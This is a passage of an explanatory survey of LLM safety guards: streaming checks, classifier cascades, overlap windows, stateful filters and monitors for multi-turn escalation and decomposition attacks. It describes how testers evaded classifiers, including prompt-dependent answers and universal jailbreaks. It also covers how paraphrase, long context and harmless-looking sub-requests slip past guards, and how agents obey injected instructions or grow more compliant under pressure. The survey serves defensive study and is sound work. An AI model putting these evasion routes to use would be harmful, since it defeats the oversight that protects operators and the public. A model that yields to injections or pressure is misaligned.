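Yu and colleagues' guard, SentGuard, decides at the end of each sentence, which takes about a tenth as many checks as deciding at every token. It also has a third verdict, "uncertain", which is like the region between Wald's two thresholds. An operator can treat this verdict as a reason to stop or to keep reading.

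SentGuard also saves time by checking one sentence while the model writes the next. Yu and colleagues estimated the savings by simulating runs in which each check takes 36 milliseconds. If the model paused for every check, a typical response of 16 chunks would take 576 milliseconds longer. Overlapping the checks with the writing reduces this delay to 36 milliseconds at speeds of up to 160 tokens per second, because the model then takes at least 62.5 milliseconds to write a chunk of ten tokens. At 320 tokens per second, checking a chunk takes slightly longer than writing one, and the delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds.

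The table compares SentGuard with Qwen's 8-billion-parameter streaming guard on four public benchmarks. As before, a flag at any prefix of a harmless response counts as a false alarm.

| Benchmark | Caught within two sentences: SentGuard | Caught within two sentences: Qwen | False alarms: SentGuard | False alarms: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 83.5% | 76.6% | 7.9% | 10.8% |
| Safe-RLHF | 98.3% | 92.0% | 15.2% | 15.3% |
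| XSTest | 92.3% | 89.7% | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| WildGuardTest | 88.7% | 52.8% | 4.5% | 4.0% |

SentGuard's large lead on WildGuardTest comes mostly from training on partial responses. Without that training, it caught 61.3% of harmful responses within two sentences. The fifth benchmark is StreamSafe, which Yu and colleagues built themselves. Its responses include the model's reasoning, and more of them turn harmful gradually. SentGuard caught 54.6% of the harmful ones in the first sentence and 89.8% by the second. This result is less independent than the others because the researchers built StreamSafe's test and training sets together.

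StreamSafe also shows that guards flag many harmless responses when they check each one repeatedly as it is written without having been trained to do so. Qwen's full-response guard flagged 45.4% of the harmless responses at some prefix and Llama Guard 3 flagged 59.4%, compared with 12.6% for Qwen's streaming guard. Even SentGuard's average of 7.41% over the five benchmarks would be far too high for ordinary traffic, although benchmarks contain many more borderline responses than most services see.

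A guard can also process every token but report a score only once every few tokens. *PGuard* describes guards that do this by updating an internal summary at each token, so each score still reflects the whole response so far. In tests with a 122-billion-parameter model, these guards increased total response time by 0.82% to 2.26%.

### Holding text back or taking it back

Whether a service holds text back or releases it unchecked determines who is affected by a delay. Amazon's service offers both options, as the first section described. The next table shows the consequences for a model that writes 40 tokens per second and a guard that needs 36 milliseconds per check. The last column assumes that the harm begins with the chunk's first token and that the guard detects it at the next check.

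| Chunk size | Held back: wait for the first words | Released at once: harmful tokens shown |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 0.29 seconds | About 11 |
| 50 tokens | 1.29 seconds | About 51 |
| 200 tokens | 5.04 seconds | About 201 |

If one response in a thousand is harmful, holding back text in chunks of ten tokens adds a total of about five minutes (290 seconds) of waiting per harmful response. That wait is spread over a thousand people and is probably worthwhile for catching passwords or weapons instructions. With chunks of 200 tokens, the total is 84 minutes and each user waits five seconds, which loses most of the benefit of streaming. Operators who hold text back should therefore use small chunks, and those who release it unchecked have even more reason to.

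Removing text after release can still limit the harm from insults or false claims, since fewer people will read or share them. But it makes false alarms more noticeable, because a harmless answer disappears while someone is reading it.

A flag doesn't have to end the response. Lenin and colleagues leave the action to the application, which can stop the response, replace the rest of it with a safe completion, or let it finish and send it to a reviewer. A system that holds text back can also pause the display, run a second check like FreoStream's, and continue if the flag was wrong. Achenchabe and colleagues list reversible decisions as an open problem for early classification, and a short buffer makes them possible to a limited extent.

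### A cheap check before an expensive one

Running an accurate classifier on every response takes a lot of computation. Cunningham and colleagues' first exchange classifier was harder to get around than Anthropic's older pair of classifiers for prompts and responses, but it needed 50% more computation. They reduced this with a cascade, in which a small classifier checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger one. The small classifier can raise many false alarms because the exchanges it flags get a second check rather than a refusal.

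If the first stage costs c1 per exchange, the second costs c2, and a share f of the traffic goes on to the second stage, the average cost is

cost = c1 + f × c2

In the first cascade, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic. With c2 set to 1, average compute is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. Reducing the second stage's compute would therefore save little. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but a newer, more efficient second-stage model accounts for a factor of three, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade.

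Replacing the small classifier with a probe, which needs almost no compute, removed most of the remaining computation. The final system still sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage and uses roughly 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier.

| System | Computation (older pair = 100) | Production traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
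| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The 0.05% figure comes from a month when the final system scored real traffic without acting on the results. At that rate, the second check cleared about 99% of the exchanges the probe passed to it. Cunningham and colleagues compare the figure with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its first system. But the older pair in the table flagged only 0.073%, so most of the drop from 0.38% to 0.05% came before the cascade and the probe.

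The flag rate includes correct flags, so at most 0.05% of exchanges were false alarms. This isn't comparable to SentGuard's rate of 7.41%, because Anthropic's system covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which hardly anyone asks about, while SentGuard covers eight kinds of harm and was tested on benchmarks full of sensitive requests.

A cascade can't catch an attack that its first stage doesn't flag. If the first stage sends 98% of harmful exchanges to the second, and the second flags 97% of those, the system catches about 95%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold of their two-stage cascade low enough to send the vast majority of known attacks to the second stage.

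## What is missed when a response is checked piece by piece?

A guard that checks a response in chunks can miss harm even if it classifies every chunk correctly. A password may be split across two chunks, so neither contains all of it. Ten chunks may each look slightly suspicious, but none is suspicious enough to flag. A reply such as "Yes" may be harmful only because of the question it answers. In each case the guard is missing context, but the remedies differ.

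### Patterns that cross a boundary

Suppose the password "tulip42" is split, with "tulip" at the end of one chunk and "42" at the start of the next. A guard that reads each chunk separately never has the whole password in its input. The usual remedy is overlap, where the guard rereads the end of the previous chunk along with the new one. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, a documentation page for the company's guardrail toolkit, gives three sample settings. The last two columns are calculated from the chunk size and the overlap.

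| Setting | Chunk (tokens) | Overlap (tokens) | Passages always seen whole | Passages never seen whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 200 | 50 | Up to 51 tokens | Over 250 tokens |
| Low latency | 50 | 20 | Up to 21 tokens | Over 70 tokens |
| Safety first | 300 | 75 | Up to 76 tokens | Over 375 tokens |

The worst case is a passage that ends on the first token of a new chunk, because the guard then sees only that token and the overlap. Under the default setting, a 100-token passage fits in one window at about three quarters of its possible positions.

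According to the documentation, the overlap lets a check cover the whole of a sentence that spans two chunks. That works for most sentences, but not for a procedure that runs over several paragraphs. Yu and colleagues make each chunk a sentence, which avoids cutting sentences in half, but a violation can still extend over several sentences. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* warns that chunks of 128 tokens "risk missing cross-chunk violations" and recommends 200 to 256 for checks that need more context. Of the three settings in the table, only "safety first" checks text before release.

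Designers of network security software faced the same problem in the 1990s. Computers send data in packets, sometimes split into smaller fragments, and the pieces can arrive in any order. A monitor that searches each piece separately will miss any sign of an attack that extends over two of them. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, explained that a monitor has to put the pieces back together exactly as the receiving computer will. They tested four of the most popular products, and all four failed every type of test. One difficulty was that operating systems treated overlapping fragments differently, so a monitor couldn't always work out from the traffic alone what the recipient would end up with. A guard for a chatbot is in a better position than those monitors, which only watched copies of the traffic, because it usually handles the exact text that the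 service is about to send and can hold it back.

### Storing progress instead of text

For some patterns, no fixed overlap between pieces is long enough. For example, a rule might flag any line in which "PIN" appears anywhere after "account". If the guard keeps the last 50 characters of the previous piece, it can miss a line with 60 characters between the two words, and a longer overlap can miss a line with a longer gap. The guard can instead record that "account" has appeared on the current line, without keeping the text in between.

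Frost built a filter on this principle. For each pattern, the filter records how far every partial match has progressed, much as an Earley parser does for grammar rules, and updates this record with each new character. The record is the filter's persistent state, which carries over from one chunk to the next.

Each of Frost's rules consists of two patterns, and a text breaks the rule once both have appeared anywhere in it. In a test policy that he published, one rule combines the whole words "color" and "shape". Here is how the filter handles four chunks:

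| New chunk | Text so far | "color" found? | "shape" found? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "color" | "color" | Provisionally | No | Release |
| "s " | "colors " | No | No | Release |
| "color " | "colors color " | Yes, stable | No | Release |
| "shape" | "colors color shape" | Yes, stable | Provisionally | Withhold |

After the first chunk, "color" is a provisional match, like "cat" in the earlier example, and the "s" in the next chunk cancels it. In the third chunk, the space after "color" confirms that the word is complete. The match is now stable, meaning that no later text can undo it, so the filter can record it permanently. A simpler filter that recorded every match permanently would still count the "color" from the first chunk and block "colors shape", which doesn't contain the word "color".

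Frost proves that his filter withholds the same chunk as one that rescans the whole text every time a chunk arrives. This holds for every policy his pattern language can express and every way of dividing a text into chunks. He shows that after each character, the filter's stored record matches what a fresh scan would find. At the end of each chunk, both filters have therefore found the same patterns and the same broken rule, if any.

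The theorem compares two filters that receive the same chunks, so it doesn't show that the verdict is independent of the chunking. If "color shapes" arrives in one piece, it breaks no rule, but if it arrives as "color shape" and then "s", the filter withholds the first piece. The way the model or the network divides the text doesn't matter for stable matches, but it does for provisional ones, so Frost's claim that his design makes the division irrelevant is only partly true.

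To check that his code behaves as the theorem requires, Frost ran 101,653 test cases with the policy his company uses. Most came from 10,000 generated texts, each split at random in ten ways. The rest used texts that should trigger a rule, both whole and split at every possible point. The Python version, the TypeScript version and the rescanning filter agreed in every case, and in another 100,345 cases with the published policy. Frost founded the company that develops the software, and no one outside it has repeated the tests.

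Storing progress also saves time when chunks are small. The table gives the median time to process 16,384 characters in Python.

| Chunk size (characters) | Persistent state | Rescanning |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37.8 ms | 769.5 ms |
| 64 | 30.2 ms | 96.6 ms |
| 128 | 29.6 ms | 48.4 ms |
| 512 | 29.4 ms | 12.4 ms |

With 8-character chunks, the rescanning filter reads about 16.8 million characters because it starts from the beginning 2,048 times. With 512-character chunks, it reads about 270,000. Frost's filter reads 16,384 in both cases, but the rescanning filter uses Python's built-in search, which is roughly 40 times as fast per character, so rescanning is faster when there are few chunks.

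The guarantee covers only the patterns in the policy, so a paraphrase or a word spelled with a look-alike letter from another alphabet gets past the filter. Frost didn't measure how much harmful text his patterns catch, and he describes the filter as a backstop for other safeguards. The filter also withholds only the chunk that completes a forbidden combination. If "tulip" arrives in one chunk and "42" in a later one, the user still sees "tulip".

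### Weak evidence in many chunks

Evidence of harm can also be spread over many chunks, with each adding only a little. Suppose a certain phrase occurs in 82.5% of the chunks in harmful responses and in 50% of those in harmless ones. As in Wald's test, a chunk with the phrase adds log(0.825/0.5) = 0.5 to the evidence of harm, and a chunk without it subtracts 1.05. The guard stops a response when the evidence reaches 3, meaning the text is about 20 times as likely to occur in a harmful response as in a harmless one.

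If all ten chunks of a response contain the phrase, a guard that checks each chunk separately gets a score of 0.5 ten times and never stops the response. A guard that adds up the scores reaches 3 at the sixth chunk and stops it there. The total for all ten chunks would be 5, meaning the text would be about 148 times as likely in a harmful response as in a harmless one.

Lowering the threshold for separate checks to 0.5 wouldn't help, because 99.9% of harmless ten-chunk responses contain the phrase at least once. If the chunks are independent, at most 5% of harmless responses ever reach a running total of 3, but chunks on the same topic are rarely independent. And if only one response in a thousand is harmful, a response with a correctly calculated total of 5 still has only about a 13% chance of being harmful, so a total like this is a better reason to run a second check than to end the response.

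### Harm that exists only in the combination

Adding up the evidence from each piece fails when the harm lies in how the pieces fit together. For example, a hospital chatbot might be allowed to say which patient is in which room and to discuss a diagnosis by room number, but not to reveal a named patient's diagnosis. Early in a response, it names the patient in room 3 or room 4. Later, it gives a diagnosis for one of the two rooms. The four possible combinations of rooms are equally common.

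| Name given for | Diagnosis given for | Harmful? | Sum of separate evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room 3 | Room 3 | Yes | 0 |
| Room 3 | Room 4 | No | 0 |
| Room 4 | Room 3 | No | 0 |
| Room 4 | Room 4 | Yes | 0 |

Half of the harmful responses name the patient in room 3, and so do half of the harmless ones, so the name provides log(0.5/0.5) = 0 units of evidence. The diagnosis alone also provides 0. No threshold on the sum of these two values can separate the harmful responses from the harmless ones, but anyone who reads both parts can tell them apart with certainty.

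The rule for combining probabilities shows what went wrong. The evidence from parts A and B together is

log(P(A | harmful) / P(A | harmless)) + log(P(B | A, harmful) / P(B | A, harmless))

The second term is the evidence from B *given A*. Once the chatbot has named the patient in room 3, a diagnosis for room 3 occurs only in harmful responses, so this term is infinite. A running total is therefore still correct if the guard scores each new chunk given the earlier ones.

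Withholding the diagnosis prevents the harm even though the name is already on the screen, because the bad prefix is complete only when the diagnosis arrives. But the guard must still have access to the name when it checks the diagnosis. Under NVIDIA's default setting, it never receives both together if they are 300 tokens apart. Frost's two-pattern rules can connect distant parts of a text, but only if whoever wrote the policy anticipated the combination.

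A guard can keep the whole response in its window, as Lenin and colleagues' guard does, or carry a learned summary from token to token. *PGuard* compares two kinds of summary with a stateless version, which judges each token only from the generating model's current activations. The first is a set of exponential moving averages, like the one that smooths a probe's scores, but calculated from the activations. The averages have different effective lengths, so together they cover both recent and older text. After 50 more tokens, a token keeps 0.7% of its original weight in an average with an effective length of 10 tokens and 61% in one with an effective length of 100. The second is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network that learns what to keep and what to overwrite.

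With two models of 8 and 9 billion parameters, the summaries raised average F1 by 3.0 to 6.5 points on responses and by 0.3 to 1.4 points on prompts. They also made the scores steadier. When the guard used moving averages, about 93% of flagged texts had a run of at least 50 tokens scoring above 0.5, compared with 60% to 69% for the stateless version. However, the stateless version did best on prompts about cyberattacks and weapons with two of the four models tested.

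The stateless version still uses information from earlier text, because the activations at each token depend on the tokens before it. This may be why it does so well without a summary. The benchmarks also weren't designed to test combinations like the one in the hospital example, so it is unclear how much the summaries help with those. A moving average may well record that the text has mentioned a name and a diagnosis, but not which rooms they belong to.

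### Responses that make sense only with their prompt

Even a guard that reads the whole response can miss harm if it doesn't see the prompt. If a stranger asks a support chatbot, "Is the customer's password tulip42?", the answer "Yes" reveals the password, but a guard that sees only the answer can't tell. Mishra and colleagues showed that the prompt alone is also a poor basis for judging an exchange.

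Some researchers nevertheless leave the prompt out. *ForeSight* (2026), a paper on early detection of harm, includes instructions for an AI judge that sees only the response and must "judge that text alone". A judge following these instructions would have to label "Yes" harmless. Wang and colleagues instead define a streaming guard as a function of the prompt, the prefix and the newest token.

The best evidence on what the prompt adds comes from Anthropic. Its older system used one classifier for prompts and a smaller one that read only the response. People testing the system got past the response classifier by having the model write answers whose meaning depended on the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges the prompt first and then checks the response in the context of the conversation, in batches of tokens as the model writes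 it. For this they used the same type of classifier that the older system used for prompts, without any special training.

To compare the systems, Anthropic offered maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000 for attacks that could get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if, for more than five of the questions, it got answers at least half as detailed as those from a model without safeguards. The table includes two later systems, which also read the whole exchange. The 95% intervals are calculated from the counts, assuming that each vulnerability was discovered independently.

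| System | Red-team queries | Serious vulnerabilities | Per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10–32 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1–32 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 3–21 |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1–28 |

The exchange classifier's rate is less than half that of the older pair, but it is based on only two vulnerabilities. If the two systems were equally secure, testers who found 15 vulnerabilities in total would find about four in the exchange classifier on average, and two or fewer about 25% of the time. The attack times also suggest that the exchange classifier is more secure. Four attacks on the older pair got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours by the testers' own estimates. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did, and it took 100 hours.

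Together, the three systems that read the exchange had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. A difference this large from the older system's rate would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, so the combined evidence is stronger. But the later tests aren't simple repetitions of the first, because they used newer classifiers, replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers more help.

The first comparison also changed more than the classifier's access to the prompt. The exchange classifier uses a larger model than the old response classifier did, which accounts for the extra 50% of computation and may explain some of the improvement. The exchange classifier also protected Claude Opus 4, while the older pair protected Claude Sonnet 3.7. Cunningham and colleagues think this difference matters little, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

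Finding no successful attack in a test doesn't prove that none exists. In a conference abstract about the two-stage cascade, Cunningham and colleagues report that in over 560,000 queries, no attack got all eight questions answered in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. But experts working outside the reward program used substantial effort and automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for that system, which are attacks that work on most questions in a field. After about 1,736 hours of work on the final system, which starts with a probe, testers found no attack that got even half the detail of an unprotected model's answers on all eight questions.

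### A short harm in a long text

A classifier can more easily overlook a short harmful part in a longer text. A prompt may include a long report or a whole codebase, and the classifier has to combine scores for thousands of tokens into one verdict. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* describes several ways to combine them, including a plain average, an average weighted toward certain tokens, and the highest average over any short run of tokens.

 

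That 2026 paper credits one version of the last method to Kramár, Engels and colleagues, who tested such choices at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Their probes read prompts, not responses, and are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on very long ones, mostly made up of ordinary code. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

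| How the probe combines token scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Sum of the maximums from 20 scorers | 9.5% | 0% | 82.1% |

The plain average fails because harmless text dilutes the harmful part. If 100 harmful tokens have a logit of 4 and 99,900 harmless ones have a logit of −4, the average is −3.99, almost the same as for a harmless text. Taking the maximum avoids dilution, but each extra token is another chance of a false alarm, and the long prompts contain hundreds of thousands of tokens. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds without using any long prompts, so the thresholds did not account for this effect.

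Averaging scores over ten tokens at a time smooths out stray scores on single tokens without diluting a harmful sentence. Another probe, trained directly on long prompts, did about as well. It missed 1.3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts, but it cost 22 times as much to train.

None of these methods would help with the ten weak chunks in the earlier example. If the guard scores each chunk separately, the average and the maximum are both 0.5 whether the response contains one such chunk or ten. A guard therefore needs a maximum to catch a single harmful sentence and a running total to catch weak evidence spread over a whole response.

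## Can harm spread over many turns be detected?

A guard that reads a whole response can still miss harm that builds up over several turns of a conversation, where a turn is one user message and the model's response to it. In gradual escalation, the user starts with acceptable questions and moves toward a forbidden one, so the later turns are openly harmful. In decomposition, the user divides a harmful task into smaller requests so that every turn looks harmless.

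In the example of the neighbor's Wi-Fi, one user asks how Wi-Fi passwords work, then why weak ones are easy to guess, and finally how to guess the neighbor's. A guard that reads only the last turn can catch this escalation. Another user breaks the task into parts, asking where routers have their default password printed, how to connect a device with it, and whether the owner gets a notification. Each question in this decomposition could come from someone setting up a router at home. A perfect single-turn classifier would catch every escalation, though perhaps only when the model was about to comply, but it would never catch a decomposition.

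Multi-turn attacks have repeatedly defeated defenses tuned to single messages. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which these attacks had success rates above 90%.

There are two ways to define harm of this kind. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, use the scores of classifiers. In their definition, a conversation accumulates risk if it violates the policy as a whole, every turn scores below the threshold of a classifier that reads only that turn, and a score that uses the history does reach its threshold. Whether a conversation fits this definition depends on the classifier, so a better single-turn classifier makes the problem smaller. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, instead define decomposition by what the requests achieve:

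requests 1 to k together are enough for the harmful goal, but no single request is

No improvement in judging single requests can solve a problem defined this way.

### Catching an escalation before the model complies

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) simulates users who keep pressing after a model has refused. Every model tested became more likely to comply as the conversation went on. The share of safe responses from GPT-OSS-20B, for example, fell from 46% to 28% when the researchers extended the conversations to as many as 101 turns. Over the same conversations, Llama Guard rated more of the simulated users' messages as safe. A message such as "Can you expand on the second point?" is harmless in isolation but can continue a harmful request. A guard that reads only user messages would therefore have less evidence of harm as the responses got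 worse. The researchers caution that the accumulated context may not be the only cause of the decline.

To measure whether a detector reacts in time, Yan and colleagues locate the compliance point, the first turn in which at least two of three classifiers judge the model's response harmful. The detection lead is then

lead = turn of the compliance point − turn of the first alarm

Their detector reads each user message before the model answers it, so at a lead of 0 the system can still refuse the request that the model was about to fulfill. A negative lead means the user has already received a harmful response. The table shows results on the largest of their three test sets, in which the harmless conversations cover the same topics as the attacks.

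| System | Approach | Average lead (turns) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Judges each turn separately | −0.53 | 22.4% |
| SelfDefend | Judges each turn separately | −0.07 | 22.0% |
| TARS | Changes the chatbot's own weights | 0.38 | 5.9% |
| SafeDream | Accumulates risk over turns | 1.11 | 7.9% |

SafeDream gives each turn a risk score, converts it to log-odds and subtracts the average log-odds of harmless conversations. It adds up the differences in a CUSUM, a running total that never falls below zero. Suppose the average for harmless conversations is −3 and three turns score 0.12, 0.18 and 0.27, or log-odds of about −2, −1.5 and −1. The total rises to 1, 2.5 and 4.5. With a threshold of 4, the system raises an alarm at the third turn, although every turn scored well below 0.5.

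When the total is close to the threshold, SafeDream uses a small network to simulate how the model's internal state would develop over the next three turns. It does eight runs with messages from known attacks and eight with harmless messages. If the attack messages would increase the total much more than the harmless ones, the system raises the alarm early. In tests with parts of the system removed, this simulation accounted for most of the early warning, while the CUSUM kept false alarms down.

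The simulation measures how the model would react to further pressure, not whether the user intends to apply any, so a harmless user could also trigger an alarm if the conversation has left the model easy to persuade. The average lead also doesn't show how many attacks the system caught in time. An average of one turn could mean that every alarm came one turn early, or that half came three turns early and the other half one turn late.

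### What a monitor keeps from earlier turns

A monitor can reread the whole conversation at every turn, read only the last few turns, or carry information forward from earlier turns. The table compares these designs for a conversation of 20 turns of 300 tokens each.

| What the monitor uses | What it can lose | Tokens read in total |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation, reread at every turn | Nothing, but it may overlook a short harmful part | 63,000 |
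| The last five turns | Anything older | 27,000 |
| The new turn and a running summary | Details that the summary leaves out | 6,000, plus the summaries |
| The new turn and an accumulated score | Everything except the strength of the evidence | 6,000 |

Rereading takes less computation if the monitor is a language model that reads from left to right, because it can store its internal representations of earlier turns. The operator then needs memory to hold those representations for every open conversation.

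*DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that carries a learned summary of the conversation from turn to turn. A small encoder turns each user message into a list of numbers, and a gated recurrent unit, the kind of network that *PGuard* uses within a response, uses that list to update the summary, which is stored as 2,048 numbers. The classifier reads the summary together with the new message, so an openly harmful request doesn't get lost in the history. The researchers, who work at the security company Highflame, tested the monitor on 210 multi-turn attacks and 800 harmless conversations. It caught 83% of the attacks with a precision of 86%, or false alarms on about 3.5% of the harmless conversations. Each check took 19 milliseconds, compared with 43 for Llama Guard 4 and 125 for IBM's Granite Guardian.

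Some general-purpose guards scored higher when given only the last five turns instead of the whole conversation. Llama Guard 4's F1 rose from 0.42 to 0.51, and that of GPT-5 nano, a small general model used as a judge, rose from 0.58 to 0.65. Qwen3Guard's stayed at 0.51. The guards that improved apparently had trouble finding the relevant part of a longer text, and this outweighed the value of the extra context. But the best number of turns to include depends on the attack.

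The comparison between DeepContext and the other guards is less fair than it looks. The attacks had a median length of 7 turns and the harmless conversations a median of 4, so a detector could partly distinguish them by counting turns. DeepContext also trained on other samples from some of the test datasets. The average time to detection is misleading too, because Qwen3Guard averaged 3.12 turns, compared with DeepContext's 4.24, but caught only 36% of the attacks.

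An accumulated score is simpler than a learned summary, but how it combines the turns matters. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, considers a filter that gives each user message a score based on suspicious phrases. Averaging these scores would hide persistence, just as it does with the chunks of a response. Corll's formula, which has a threshold of 0.7, adds to the highest score instead:

score = highest message score + 0.45 × share of messages with a match + 0.15 × (number of categories matched − 1)

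The filter adds further bonuses when the scores keep rising or the user repeats nearly the same message. Four messages that each score 0.5 in the same category now get a combined score of 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, and the filter blocks the request. It caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and flagged 1.2% of 10,066 harmless conversations.

Corll built nearly all the attacks from suspicious sentences in an existing dataset, so these tests suited a filter that looks for suspicious phrases. In two other datasets, where the attacks use innocent wording throughout, the filter caught none. In a pure decomposition, where each turn looks harmless on its own, no turn raises the accumulated score.

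The formula also weakens as a conversation gets longer, because harmless messages lower the share of messages that match. A conversation whose worst message scores 0.3 reaches the threshold only if at least 89% of its messages match. Of the 54 missed attacks, 15 were escalations that began with harmless messages. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) avoids this particular weakness.

Written summaries can preserve more information than scores. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) tested a monitor that summarizes each interaction and then combines the summaries into one report. The monitor detected more misuse this way than by reading the agent's actions and reasoning directly, and the gain was larger when the monitor was a newer model. A summary can still leave out the detail that matters, such as the room numbers in the hospital example from the previous section.

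### Why long conversations hide more

Even a guard that reads the whole text misses more harm as the text gets longer. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 guards on harmful and harmless passages inserted into neutral text of up to about 32,000 words. Average recall, the share of harmful passages detected, was 50 percentage points lower in the longest texts than in texts of about 250 words. The share of harmless texts that the guards passed hardly changed. The table shows recall for four of the guards, counting the "controversial" label from Qwen's guard as unsafe.

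| Guard | 256 words | 1,024 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 68.9% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.9% | 89.2% | 87.0% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B | 84.6% | 79.8% | 68.7% | 18.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1% | 37.7% | 25.9% | 14.5% |

Guards differ greatly, so a loss of 50 points isn't inevitable. But the problem also affects shorter texts. When the neutral text came from real chatbot conversations, the average recall of six guards fell from 68.7% at about 250 words to 44.0% at 2,000, a length that many conversations exceed.

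To test whether length alone caused the drop, the researchers also filled the texts with copies of the harmful passage. Recall then fell by 18 points between the shortest and longest texts, compared with 51 points when the filler was harmless, so most of the loss comes from dilution by harmless text. Measurements inside six of the guards support this. Language models weight earlier tokens by estimated relevance, a mechanism called attention, and the weight on the harmful passage when the guard gave its verdict fell by a factor of three to five. Showing the guards only the harmful passage raised recall from 47.8% to 70.2%, while showing them an equal amount of random filler lowered it to 24.0%.

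Larger models have the same weakness. Martin and Roger's *Classifier Context Rot* reports that when frontier models such as Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4 are used as classifiers, they miss dangerous actions by coding agents more often in longer transcripts.

In Chen, Wu and Hu's best remedy, a guard that finds no harm in the whole text checks segments of 64 to 512 words separately and flags the text if it flags any segment. For conversations, this raised the average F1 on harmful texts from 47.0% to 71.0%, but most texts had to be read twice. The remedy suits an escalation, where one openly harmful turn may be buried in a long history. It doesn't help with a decomposition, because each segment is harmless. To catch both, a monitor has to examine each turn closely and also combine information from distant turns.

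### Finding a task divided into harmless requests

The best-known dataset of decomposed tasks is DecomposedHarm, from *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, a 2025 paper by Yueh-Han Chen, Nitish Joshi and colleagues. Pramod and colleagues describe and build on it. Its section on AI agents contains 582 harmful tasks, each divided into 3 to 13 requests with a median of seven, and 583 harmless sequences. People checked the decompositions, and a label marks the request at which the harmful goal becomes achievable. Yueh-Han Chen's team proposed sequential monitors, which are language models that judge after each user message whether the messages so far together serve a harmful goal. They also found that mixing in unrelated harmless requests makes the harmful goal harder to recognize.

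The original dataset contains only user messages, so Pramod and colleagues had a language model, Gemma 4, write the agent's responses and simulate its tools, such as email and file storage. They made a harder version of each harmful task by inserting a harmless request into each gap between requests with 50% probability, which adds about three requests to a typical task. They also included prompt injections, in which the agent obeys a malicious instruction hidden in something it reads, such as an email.

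DecomposedHarm's scoring counts any flag up to the labeled request as a success, so a monitor that flags the first message of every harmful task gets a perfect score for timing. Pramod and colleagues' main innovation is to judge timing by a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In one example, an agent agrees to send a phishing email at message 25 and forwards stolen data to the attacker at message 68, so a first flag between those messages is on time. The window typically covers 10 messages in a decomposition and 2 in a prompt injection.

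The table shows results with Gemma 4 as the monitor and a 10% limit on false alarms. "Caught" counts a flag at any point, and "on time" requires the first flag to fall inside the harm window. The researchers chose the best threshold for each column separately.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Decompositions caught | Decompositions on time | Injections caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% |
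| The whole conversation, all requests together | 95.6% | 16.6% | No usable threshold |
| User and tool messages, with a prompt from the 2025 paper | 94.4% | 13.6% | No usable threshold |
| The whole conversation, the agent's current action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% |
| Quotations extracted from the conversation | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% |

Monitors that judged the requests together recognized most decompositions but were almost useless against prompt injections. The whole-conversation version flagged at least 63% of harmless injection tests at any threshold, because it reacted to the malicious instruction in the text even though the model had ignored it. Asking the same monitor to judge the agent's current action solved this problem and barely reduced its detection of decompositions.

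Seeing earlier turns helped monitors less than one might expect. A monitor that read only the agent's current message caught 78% of the decompositions, although by definition no single request is enough for the harmful goal. The monitor reads the agent's actions, not the user's requests, and in many of these tasks the agent does something openly harmful well before the last request. An agent's message can also repeat what it learned in earlier turns, which gives the monitor some of the history. A chatbot that only answers questions might reveal less, so the 78% may not carry over to ordinary conversations.

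Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often at preparatory steps that didn't cause harm themselves. But the monitor that judged all requests together lost most of its credit by flagging the user's message just before the agent's first harmful commitment, which is an excellent time to flag if the aim is to prevent harm. Counting flags up to four messages before the window as on time raised the share of decompositions caught on time by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors compared. The published figures are somewhat optimistic, though, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the test data. Fixing the thresholds beforehand lowered the on-time share by about 12 points on average.

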